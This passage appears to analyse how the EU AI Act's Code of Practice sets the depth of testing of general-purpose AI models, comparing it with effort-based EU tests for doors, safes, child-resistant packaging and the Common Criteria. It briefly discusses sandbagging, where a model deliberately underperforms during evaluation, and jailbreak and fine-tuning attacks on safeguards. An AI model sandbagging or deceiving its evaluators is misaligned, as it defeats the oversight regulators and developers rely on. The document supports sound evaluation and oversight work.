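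The code's meaning can also change without a new edition. Its recitals provide for interpretation in line with guidance from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office could therefore raise the expected effort by issuing guidance. If the reasoning in the Irish case on crushed stone carries over to AI, the office could hardly do the same to a cited standard.

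Signing the code still has practical advantages. UGGC Avocats reports that the Commission has announced stricter checks on providers that do not sign. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission also takes commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine.

### What Appendix 3 requires

Appendix 3 of the chapter contains the rules on model evaluations. It applies to the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before putting a model on the market and again after certain later changes. Lighter checks during development, such as automated tests at set points in training, do not have to follow it.

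Under the rigour requirement (3.1), evaluations must have internal validity (the result is accurate for the test itself), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility (other people can obtain the result again). Samwald and colleagues list ways to show internal validity, including "large enough sample sizes", statistical power, and repeated runs with prompts of different strength.

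Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect that exists, and it gives the phrase "large enough" some definite meaning. If a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of a hundred, fifty attempts have only about a 40% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.99^50). An 80% chance takes about 160 attempts. As under Article 9, though, the company decides what rate of dangerous behaviour the test should be able to detect.

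The elicitation clause (3.2) is the central one for testing depth. The glossary defines elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities, so that testers can measure the full range that someone could probably attain. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during the test.

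Deception includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. Such a model can fail a task fifty times, and the usual calculation from repeated failures would then underestimate its ability. Many attempts therefore cannot replace the other kinds of elicitation effort. Fine-tuning, for example, may work better because it changes the model's behaviour directly.

The clause gives examples of suitable measures:

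- adapting test-time computing, the processing a model uses while it works on an answer
- adapting rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send
- adapting scaffolding and tools
- fine-tuning
- prompt engineering, the search for wording that gets better results

These are examples, so a signatory that leaves one out does not automatically break the code. They do not explicitly include the number of attempts, although computing and rate limits both affect it.

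The duties depend heavily on the term "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, "beyond best practice". JTC 21's draft on risk management, by contrast, requires only generally accepted good practice. A signatory would therefore have to consider a newly published way of breaking safeguards sooner than a provider following that draft. The code allows a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk, so a model that cannot write a working program probably needs no elaborate hacking test.

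The clause then sets two minimum levels. Signatories must at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misusers in their risk scenarios, and they must match the expected use of the model. The first minimum is an attack budget without a number, because testers must use as much effort and skill as the attacker would. But signatories write the scenarios themselves, in whatever number and detail is "appropriate", so a provider whose only modelled misuser is a lone amateur with a subscription need only match that person's elicitation capabilities.

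Elsewhere in the chapter, the drafters evidently thought it workable to describe model thieves in figures, but they gave none for people who misuse a model through its ordinary interface. Signatories must protect their models against theft, and the threats they consider include outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Ten people working for three months would spend about 600 person-days, while five evaluators working for four weeks would spend 100. The comparison is rough, since evaluators know the model well and may have a version without safeguards, but it suggests how much effort testing would require if misusers were defined in a similar way.

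The requirement to match expected use is easier to check. If the provider plans to offer its model inside a programming assistant that can run commands, the tests must include equivalent tools. The provider must also consider how customers already use similar models, if it knows of those uses and cannot rule them out for its own model. The requirement does not cover scaffolds that outsiders invent after launch. A separate rule partly covers them by requiring signatories to apply a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for under-elicitation and later gains in capability, but the code does not fix its size.

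Clause 3.3 of the appendix, on safeguards, ties the depth of testing to risk more directly than any other clause. Signatories must test their safeguards broadly and deeply, in proportion to how much their case for releasing the model depends on them. The tests must include fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). For example, if a provider concedes that its model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen but relies on a filter to block the answers, it has to attack the filter hard. It would have much less to prove about the filter if the model lacked that knowledge.

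**People, access and time (3.4).** Evaluation teams need technical skill and subject knowledge. The code suggests a relevant doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years' experience as qualifications. Teams must have adequate access to the model, which may include its internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need adequate computing, staff and engineering support, partly to spot software faults and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

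The appendix requires that teams have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. Because the figure is an example, it is not a strict minimum. A signatory that allowed ten days would have to explain why, but it could point to a simple test that the team had used before. The 20 days cover the whole project, so a team that spends fifteen of them building its test has five left for elicitation. The code does not specify how many people should share the work.

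A harmonised standard probably could not simply copy this clause, because most of it concerns a company's competence and resources, and the Commission's checklist discourages such provisions.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access, information and time (3.5). They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. Under one of two exceptions, a signatory may go without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but found no qualified ones. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

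The other exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant state-of-the-art but "light-weight" benchmarks. This saves a lot of repeated work on minor updates, but it lets a fairly shallow test determine whether a deep one takes place. A model that outperforms the old one only with good scaffolding might therefore avoid the deeper test. The code partly guards against this by requiring a sufficiently wide safety margin where uncertainty remains.

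Finally, signatories must report to the AI Office how they elicited the model's capabilities and what access and resources the evaluators had. They must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. An official could tell from five transcripts that a model kept refusing or that its tools had broken, but not whether it would have succeeded if given fifty attempts.

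### The indicators that the third draft dropped

At an earlier stage, the code was likely to contain more figures. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had three levels: commitments, measures under them, and key performance indicators (KPIs) for tracking whether providers had carried out each measure. The chairs described the KPIs as preliminary examples, some of them quantitative, and expected the final code to be more detailed, especially in its KPIs.

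The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, removed all the KPIs. The chairs wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and told readers not to expect KPIs in the final text. They said the draft aimed for a simpler and more streamlined structure, but gave no separate reason for this change. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news summary, links the removal to a wish to give providers flexibility in how they achieve the code's safety aims.

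A principle in both drafts helps to explain the decision. The chairs wanted to balance specific requirements with the flexibility to keep up with technology, and they worried about metrics that providers could satisfy without serving the purpose. A fixed number of attempts could become outdated, and providers could meet it without serving its purpose. But the same drafts also state that measures should be specific enough for providers to understand clearly how to meet them, and "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation is not especially specific.

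With a numerical indicator, a provider would know before testing how much it had to do. The final code replaced indicators with reporting, so the provider decides how deeply to test, reports what it did, and learns afterwards whether the AI Office agrees. The office therefore needs staff who can recognise weak elicitation in a report. The chairs saw this need, and in July 2025 they supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and recommended higher pay and faster recruitment.

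### What developers report

According to Arab48's Arabic news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation with what Appendix 3.2 requires. The table gives the main findings. A "helpful-only" version of a model is trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals.

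| Developer and model | Repeated attempts | Tools and scaffolding | Fine-tuned or helpful-only versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Five on long virology tasks | Tools in tests on weapons and hacking, with resets and automatic summaries in one hacking test | Helpful-only versions in tests on weapons |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve on hacking challenges and simulated networks | Tools in hacking tests, and scaffolding "where relevant" | Custom training "where relevant" |
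| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 in hacking tests, and 50 in tests of deceptive behaviour | Scaffolding in tests on hacking, machine-learning research and deception | None listed |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The three developers that reported anything had used most of the measures that the code lists, but in different amounts, which could matter a great deal. A model that succeeds in 4% of attempts, as in the earlier example, has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts, but only about 39% in twelve and 18% in five. The three developers' figures come from different tests, so nobody can use them to rank the developers. But a reader who saw the success rates without the number of attempts could easily misread them.

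A count of attempts alone can also mislead. For its tests on machine-learning research, Google DeepMind reported 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Both sets total about 32 hours. Which set tests the model more deeply depends on the task, since short runs give the model more fresh starts and long ones give it time to finish something difficult. The short runs would rank higher under a clause that counted only attempts, and lower under one that counted only minutes per attempt.

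According to the institute's entry on OpenAI, the company's system card (a public report on a model and its tests) mentions custom training, scaffolding and prompting but does not specify which evaluations used them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell, for example, whether the hacking result came from a fine-tuned model. The code also requires signatories to match the effort of likely misusers, but none of the institute's entries identifies which misuser a test was meant to match.

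The comparison is limited evidence of compliance because it relies on what the companies published, and a company can elicit a model carefully without saying so. The reports that signatories owe the AI Office may contain more than the public system cards. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and Arab48 notes that models already on the market by then have a transition period. This covers Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok-4, so the code can hardly be the reason for Google DeepMind's relatively detailed account, and xAI's silence about Grok-4 does not by itself show a breach.

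The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent companies its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. One set of requests dealt with safety and security, including independent external evaluations. Arab48 wrote in October that the Commission was reviewing replies on safety and security from more than 30 companies, but Mondaq gives that number for a separate set of requests on training data and copyright. The Commission has not named the recipients.

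### Why a passed test would not change a model's category

Meeting a harmonised standard could not assure a developer that its model falls outside the systemic-risk category, and so outside Article 55, even if thorough testing found little. For general-purpose models, the presumption in Article 40(1) covers the obligations in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V of the Act. Section 2 contains duties for all such models, for instance on documentation and copyright. Section 3 contains Article 55, so the law could presume that a provider had tested its model adequately. Articles 51 and 52, which determine which models carry systemic risk, are in Section 1, so the presumption does not cover them.

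Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations (ten trillion trillion). Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it must substantiate this, and the Commission can reject the argument.

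Test results can support that argument, since Article 51 refers to indicators and benchmarks as ways of assessing capabilities. Annex XIII, which guides the Commission when it designates a model, also lists benchmarks and evaluations, alongside the model's size, training data and computing, and number of users. A model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market even if it performs poorly in tests.

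A standard would probably still help the provider persuade the Commission, which would find it awkward to dismiss results from a method it had itself cited in the Official Journal. However, the burden stays with the provider.

Elicitation effort matters at least as much for classification as for the testing duty. The Act compares a model's capabilities with those "recorded" in the most advanced models, and the comparison is fair only if equal effort went into eliciting both. The model above succeeds in 4% of attempts, so it scores 18% if its developer allows five attempts. A rival with exactly the same ability scores 39% if its developer allows twelve, and the first developer can then claim that its own model is well behind the frontier.

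The Commission could also fix the level of effort for this purpose under Article 51(3) of the Act. It can amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block. Such an act could name a benchmark and specify how many attempts and which tools testers must allow. Unlike a standard, it would bind everyone, and the standards bodies would have no formal part in writing it.

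The chairs of the code drafted the safety chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the compute threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider thresholds based on capabilities and to create a fast, reliable way for providers to contest the presumption. Both ideas seem sensible, but they would increase the reward for shallow testing. A developer that stops testing early may avoid an expensive safeguard under Article 55, but under a capability threshold it might avoid the whole set of duties. Training compute is a crude measure, but a developer cannot lower it by testing less.

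### Evaluation rules in the absence of a standard

A harmonised standard for these models appears to be years away. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported in November 2025 that the Commission was delaying the work to try out the code first. Companies could remain without legal certainty until at least 2030. That date looks realistic, since at the pace of EN 18286, which took 41 months, a request in January 2027 would lead to a citation around June 2030.

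The delay has some advantages. By 2030 the AI Office should have read many reports on how developers elicit their models' capabilities, and a committee could base its numbers on these reports rather than guesses. The code can also change faster than a standard. Its chairs proposed regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases.

A harmonised standard could even reduce the required effort. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on the code only until such a standard exists. If the committee adopted JTC 21's less demanding definition of the state of the art, providers could replace a duty to work at the forefront of research with a duty to follow accepted practice, and also gain a presumption of conformity. The Commission could refuse to cite such a standard, but it might be reluctant to do so after waiting so long.

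In the meantime, the Commission has adopted detailed rules for running its own tests. The Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to do so. Before requesting access, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) page.

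The regulation gives the Commission broad powers to request access to a model. The Commission may ask for the weights (the model's internal parameters), the source code, and the means to inspect and alter the system while it runs. With the weights, evaluators can fine-tune the model. The Commission may also request every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not spoil the test. It can require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators try.

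The regulation does not set a required level of elicitation. Each decision to request access must specify the technical means and the time limit, and the access must suit the aims of the evaluation, but the Commission and its experts choose how much effort to put into elicitation. They can therefore go far beyond what the provider did, and a provider cannot know in advance what depth of testing its own results will have to withstand.

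The regulation is more exact about the experts' independence, requiring the Commission to consider shared ownership, management or staff, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months. The Commission can choose experts through an open call, through public procurement, or from its Scientific Panel. *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, in The Brussels Times, describes the panel, which has 60 members and whose remit includes evaluation methods and the classification of models. According to Arab48, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, mentioned the panel's recommendations in October 2026 and told reporters that the Commission was advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes. Until a standard exists, such advice could become the most practical source of figures on testing depth.

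The AI Office is developing a system to score the external evaluators that providers hire under the code on their qualifications and their independence from the provider. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's page *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts were broadly positive but raised questions and concerns, including how to score financial and management independence. The office says the resulting report reflects its current views, which may change.

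The office has since turned to "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. On 27 November 2026 it invited experts to a workshop on the subject, planned for January 2027 (the European Commission's *Call for participants*). Embedded evaluators could see models a company uses only internally, its incident records, and its plans for new training methods. They could also watch how the company's testers elicit a model, and notice if a team stopped as soon as it had a reassuring result.

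In its call, the office asks how long embedded evaluators should stay, how they could widen an assessment once it has begun, and on what grounds a company may delay or redact parts of their findings. The list of questions, which the office describes as incomplete, does not include how many attempts the evaluators should make or how much fine-tuning they should do.

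## European tests that already specify an attacker's effort

The AI Office has not yet set the number of attempts, but several older European tests state how long an attacker may work and with what tools. To test a burglar-resistant front door, a laboratory attacks it for three minutes with screwdrivers and wedges, or for twenty with heavy power tools, depending on the class the manufacturer wants. Tests for safes and child-resistant bottles are about as specific. The closest match to AI testing is security certification for computer products, which scores an attack by the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it needs. It is also the only one of the four that can lead to a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

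### Doors: a tool set and a clock

The standard EN 1627 sorts doors, windows and shutters into classes by how well they resist forced entry. Its companion, EN 1630, describes the manual attack used to test them. The table follows *Standardisation concernant les éléments de façade résistant à l’effraction* (Kinnaert and Detremmerie, 2023), an overview from the Belgian building research centre Buildwise. The tools for each class include those of the classes below it.

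| Class | Assumed burglar | Main tools added | Resistance time | Total test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC 1N | Amateur | Small simple tools, physical force | No timed attack | No timed attack |
| RC 2 | Amateur | Screwdriver, pliers, wedges, saws | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| RC 3 | Experienced | Crowbar, small hammer, hand drill | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| RC 4 | Seasoned | Heavy hammer, axe, bolt cutters, cordless drill | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
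| RC 5 | Seasoned | Electric drill, jigsaw, sabre saw, angle grinder | 15 minutes | 40 minutes |
| RC 6 | Seasoned | Sledgehammer, steel wedge, more powerful electric tools | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |

(The standard itself counts eight classes, because the two lowest levels each have a variant without requirements for the glass.)

The two time limits measure different things. SIST's *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021), the Slovenian edition of EN 1627, defines resistance time as the time the tester spends working on the door, including tool changes of less than five seconds each. Total test time also includes rests, longer tool changes, and pauses for the team to study the damage and decide what to try next. In class RC 2, the tester can spend up to twelve of the fifteen minutes resting and thinking. An AI clause would need similar definitions, since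 a limit of one hour per task could either include or exclude the time the model spends waiting for a slow tool.

The team first runs a preliminary test to look for the door's weakest points and the most effective tools. It then attacks a new specimen in the main test, and the class's three-minute limit applies to this second attack. Much of the skill in AI elicitation also goes into finding an approach that works, so a clause could separate exploration from the measured attempts. If it counted only the measured attempts, a developer could skip the exploration and still meet the required number.

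It is easy to tell whether the tester has broken in. The 2011 edition of EN 1630, reproduced in SIST's *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2012), defines an accessible opening as one that a test block of a set size can pass through. One permitted block is a 400 by 250 millimetre rectangle.

The standard also sets requirements for the people who carry out the attack. A 2019 draft of the current edition, which SIST circulated for comment, requires at least two team members able to perform the test, though only one may attack each area. They must know how burglars currently work and be "well-motivated to maintain a sustained burglary attack". The laboratory must film both stages. A three-minute limit would mean little without these rules on the testers' competence, but the Commission's checklist for AI standards discourages requirements of this kind.

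Each class is based on a short description of the burglar. BFH's *Testing services for burglary resistance*, from an accredited Swiss laboratory, describes the burglar in the second class as an opportunist who has little time, knows little about the door and avoids risk. The burglar in the highest class expects a large haul, comes very well prepared and does not worry about noise. The code of practice for general-purpose models likewise calls for providers to match the misusers in the providers' own scenarios. For doors, however, the standard's committee wrote the descriptions and converted them into tools and minutes, so a manufacturer can choose a class but cannot assume a weaker burglar for it.

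The committee also decided which attacks to leave out. EN 1630 does not directly cover lock-picking. Under the 2019 draft, testers in classes 2 to 4 do not attack the glass itself to make an opening, but they do attack the parts that hold it in place. Separate standards for glass and locks cover some of these attacks. Even so, the British committee voted against all four standards in the series and appealed against their ratification, according to the national foreword in *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021), published by BSI, the British standards body. The committee believed that the standards missed known UK burglary methods, specifically attacks on locks, and that different tests of the same product would not give consistent enough results. BSI had to publish the standards anyway as a member of CEN, but it directed users to a British specification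 with stricter requirements.

The British objections apply at least as strongly to AI. A list of permitted techniques makes tests easier to compare, but an attacker will look for techniques the list omits. One national committee was not convinced that laboratories would get the same results even in a physical test with a stopwatch, a fixed tool set and a wooden or metal target.

### Safes: minutes weighted by tools

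EN 1143-1, the standard for safes and strongrooms, converts each attack into "resistance units" instead of giving the attacker a fixed number of minutes. This lets testers compare a slow attack with quiet tools and a fast attack with noisy ones. The SIST (2019) edition defines one unit as the resistance that results from using a tool with a coefficient of 1 and a basic value of 0 for one minute.

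The basic value is a fixed number of units for each tool. It represents the trouble of getting the tool, carrying it to the site and powering it, along with the knowledge needed to use it well. The coefficient is a number of units per minute, and for the standard's main list of tools it represents noise, smoke and other effects that make detection more likely. A minute with a loud tool therefore counts as more resistance than a minute with a quiet one, because the burglar runs a greater risk. The value of an attack is

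resistance value = sum of (minutes × coefficient) + sum of basic values.

Suppose, using invented values, that a drill has a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 10, and a cutting tool has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 15. A team drills for eight minutes and cuts for six to get fully into a free-standing safe. The attack scores 8 × 5 + 6 × 10 + 10 + 15 = 125 units. Grade III requires at least 120 units against complete access, so the safe passes on this attack. The team then opens an identical safe in nine minutes with the cutter alone. This attack scores 9 × 10 + 15 = 105 units, which is below the same grade III minimum.

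The lowest score counts, so the result depends on whether the laboratory thinks of the better attack. The European Certification Body certifies safes, and its *Type Test Guide* (2018) requires its laboratories to find the most effective tool the standard allows. The test leader can repeat a test without limit if the execution was not optimal, and the laboratory must record why it did not choose other tools and methods. An AI clause could borrow all three rules without specifying a number of attempts. The last rule may be the most useful, because an inspector could challenge a laboratory's stated reason for not trying fine-tuning.

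The guide's shortcut of letting the laboratory calculate part of an attack instead of carrying it out transfers less well to AI models. If a team makes two holes with a drill and two with a torch, it can work out how long four holes would take with either tool. This is reasonable for holes in steel, but in tests of an AI model, completing two of the four steps in a cyberattack gives rather little information about the other two, since the hardest step may be one of them.

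From the 1960s to the 1980s, German rules prescribed how manufacturers should build a safe and did not require a laboratory to attack it. ESSA, a European trade association for the security industry, notes in a white paper that this let any manufacturer produce a compliant safe quickly. But a burglar who had learned to open one could open all the others in a similar way. Testing by attack lets the manufacturer choose the design and makes the laboratory responsible for finding its weaknesses.

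EN 1143-1 also warns that its results depend on the skill of the testing team, and that real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than the test. The second warning is reassuring to the owner of a safe, because a burglar in a dark building works under worse conditions than a team in a laboratory. With AI, the testers often have the worse conditions. A developer has a few weeks to test a model before release, while people who want to misuse it may have months, especially if they can run it on their own computers.

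The list of permitted tools has been harder to keep current. In 2017 the committee proposed updating it to the state of the art. According to the draft, also available from SIST, nobody had changed the attack tools since the standard first appeared in the 1990s, so safes tested under earlier editions were usually less secure than safes tested under the new one. The final 2019 edition instead kept the old list nearly unchanged and put the new tools in a separate annex. A manufacturer whose product passes an additional test with these tools can add "T2" after the grade.

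The compromise protected the value of existing grades and let buyers ask for a tougher test. But a safe can still earn an ordinary grade without being tested against the newer tools. EN 1627 protects existing classes for doors in a similar way, since products classified under its 1999 and 2011 editions keep the same class under the 2021 edition. If a committee raised the number of attempts in an AI standard, companies whose models had passed the old test would have the same reason to ask for a separate label.

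### Child-resistant packaging: a panel and a demonstration

EN ISO 8317 covers reclosable child-resistant packages, such as bottles for medicines and household chemicals. It specifies tests with real children. Small children vary so much in strength and persistence that a description of an imaginary attacker would be of little use.

The full panel has 200 children aged 42 to 51 months, who work in pairs. Each child gets a package and five minutes to try to open it. If the child fails, an adult demonstrates how to open it without explaining in words, and the child gets another five minutes. For the package to pass, at least 85% of the children must fail before the demonstration, and at least 80% must still have failed after the full ten minutes.

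The demonstration is a simple form of elicitation. It teaches the child what a child at home might learn by watching a parent, and it shows how much the package's safety depends on children not knowing how to open it. For example, a package that 4% of children open before the demonstration and 35% open afterwards meets the first limit but exceeds the second. Testers of an AI safeguard could do something similar by giving participants a published jailbreak halfway through and reporting the results before and after separately.

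The standard also lets a laboratory stop before testing all 200 children if the results are already clear enough. Statistical charts determine when it may stop, whether the product is passing or failing. A similar rule would help with AI testing, where a developer can stop as soon as the results look good. Fixing the rule in advance can save money on an obviously strong or weak product without leaving the decision to someone who benefits from a pass.

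In a second panel of 100 adults aged 50 to 70, at least 90% must be able to open and properly reclose the package. Without this test, a manufacturer could pass by making a package that nobody can open. Similarly, an AI developer could make a model resist all attacks by having it refuse every request. A clause on attack attempts would probably need a companion test of whether legitimate users can still do their work.

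A panel suits some AI risks better than others. A company could recruit 200 ordinary users and measure how many get past a chatbot's safeguards in ten minutes. It would learn little about what a determined specialist could do, because such a person might be one in a million and would probably not be in the sample.

### Attack potential under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, are an international framework for evaluating the security of computer products such as payment cards, passport chips and firewalls. The developer first writes a "security target", which states what the product protects, against which threats and in what environment. A laboratory examines the product against this document, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate.

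A companion manual, the Common Evaluation Methodology, sets out how laboratories score the effort behind an attack. The score, called attack potential, has five factors. Version 3.1 of the manual assigns points to these factors as follows.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day 0, one week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
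| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is information a developer shares with partners under a confidentiality agreement, while "critical" knowledge is known to only a few people. The "window of opportunity" covers how long an attacker needs access to the product and how many samples the attack uses up. It counts as "easy" if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten samples. "Bespoke" equipment is not on general sale, perhaps because it has to be specially built.

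The laboratory adds up the points for each attack it finds. The total determines how strong an attacker would have to be, and so which level of vulnerability analysis the product can pass, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

| Points for the easiest attack | Attack potential needed | Highest level the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
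| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | AVA_VAN.5 |

In an imagined attack on an electronic controller that opens the doors of an office building, an expert (6 points) works for three weeks (4) with a manual that the manufacturer gives only to installers (3). The expert uses specialised equipment to read signals inside the device (4) and needs two samples and an hour at the building (1). The attack scores 18 points. If nobody finds an easier attack, the controller can pass level 3 but not level 4.

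A month later, the expert publishes the method as a program that anyone can run from a laptop. The next attacker needs one afternoon (0), no special skill (0), no confidential information (0) and ordinary equipment (0). Only the short visit to the building still adds a point. The score falls from 18 to 1, and an unpatched controller would now fail every level. The main advantage of scoring attacks over counting minutes at a door is that the score changes with what attackers know. Each score therefore reflects only what they knew on the date it was given.

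The scores are less exact than they look. Extending an attack from one month to two adds three points, and so does replacing a layman with a proficient person, but no experiment shows that the two changes add equal difficulty. Laboratories also have to decide who counts as an expert. The enhanced-basic band is only four points wide, so a disagreement about one factor can change the result. A group of proficient people still scores as "proficient" however large it is, although a large group may need less time.

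### How the levels direct the tester's work

Each of the five levels specifies the attacker that the product must resist and how thoroughly the laboratory must look for weaknesses.

| Level | Where the laboratory looks | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public sources | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Public sources and its own analysis of the design | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | A focused analysis that also draws on the implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-basic |
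| AVA_VAN.4 | A methodical analysis of the same material | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | An advanced methodical analysis | High |

At level 3, for example, the laboratory searches public sources, studies the design and code, and lists possible weaknesses. It then tests those that an attacker with enhanced-basic potential might be able to exploit. If one of these attacks works in the product's intended environment, the product fails. The laboratory does not have to pursue attacks that clearly require greater potential, but it reports any it finds as residual vulnerabilities.

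The levels therefore specify the attacker's effort and leave the tester's effort to judgement. A laboratory can rate an attack at four months without taking four months to test it. It can demonstrate the difficult part and estimate the rest, and its deep access to the design saves time that a real attacker would need. In door tests, the tester's effort equals the attacker's because the tester plays the burglar in real time.

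This arrangement lets laboratories assess products against very strong attackers at a bearable cost. It relies heavily on their competence and honesty, so a certification body checks their reasoning. A clause requiring AI providers to "resist an attacker with moderate potential" would be weaker without a similar check, because a provider could rate every attack it found as too difficult to matter.

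A developer also has a good deal of influence through the security target, because the certificate covers only the threats in that document. A smart card with a narrow target can still be certified at a high level. Buyers in some markets therefore demand a "protection profile", a standard set of security requirements for a kind of product, such as passport chips. The provider of a high-risk AI system has similar freedom to decide which misuse is foreseeable, but few profiles exist to limit it.

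### EUCC and its supporting documents

The EU has built its own certification scheme, EUCC, on the Common Criteria. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482 established the scheme, which has applied in full since 27 February 2025. Its certificates have two assurance levels, "substantial", which corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or 2, and "high", which corresponds to AVA_VAN.3 to 5. A manufacturer cannot assess its own product under the scheme.

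General scoring rules fit some products badly. With a smart card, the first successful attack may take an expert months in a laboratory, while repeating it on a stolen card takes an hour. A supporting document on smart cards therefore scores the two stages separately, as "identification" and "exploitation", and adds the scores. The document also sets its own points and thresholds. A card must reach 31 points to resist an attacker with high potential, compared with 25 in the general table.

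Specialists from laboratories, manufacturers and certification bodies developed this document over many years under an earlier European agreement. They could revise its points as attacks became easier, or add new kinds of attack, without changing the Common Criteria. EUCC has adopted this approach with its "state-of-the-art documents", and an annex to the regulation lists the ones that laboratories must apply. A group of national authorities can endorse new versions, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes.

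Splitting the material between two documents is sensible. The base standard requires testers to consider time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment, and this requirement has needed little revision. The supporting document defines these terms for a particular technology in a particular year. By contrast, the committee for safes put its tool list in the standard itself, and the list hardly changed for about two decades.

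Updates under EUCC still take some legal work, because changing the binding annex requires amending the regulation. This can be reasonably quick. The Commission adopted an amendment in December 2024, less than eleven months after the original regulation, to include a newer edition of the Common Criteria. By comparison, EN 18286 took 41 months.

Secrecy is a harder problem. The smart-card specialists restrict who can see their detailed catalogue of attack methods because it would help criminals. An AI standard might need a similar catalogue of effective jailbreaks. But the Court of Justice has insisted on free public access to standards that form part of EU law, and a provider could fairly complain if it had to pass a test that it could not read. A public document could perhaps describe the kinds of attack and the effort required, while laboratories kept the working examples private.

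An EUCC certificate normally lasts no more than five years. Its holder must watch for new vulnerabilities and analyse their impact, which includes recalculating the attack potential where relevant. In the door controller example, the manufacturer could not just cite the original 18 points once the program was public.

### Article 42(2) and the legal effect of each test

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system with a certificate or statement of conformity under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. The presumption applies only if the scheme's references have been published in the Official Journal, and only "in so far as" the certificate or statement covers those requirements.

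This limit resembles the words "to the extent" in Article 40(1), but the presumption has a different basis. Under Article 40(1), it rests on the provider having followed a standard, often without an outside check. Before a provider gets an EUCC certificate, a laboratory attacks the product and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. The certificate also gives the level of vulnerability analysis, so the provider knows what kind of attacker was assumed. EU law therefore already contains a presumption based on a stated amount of attacker effort.

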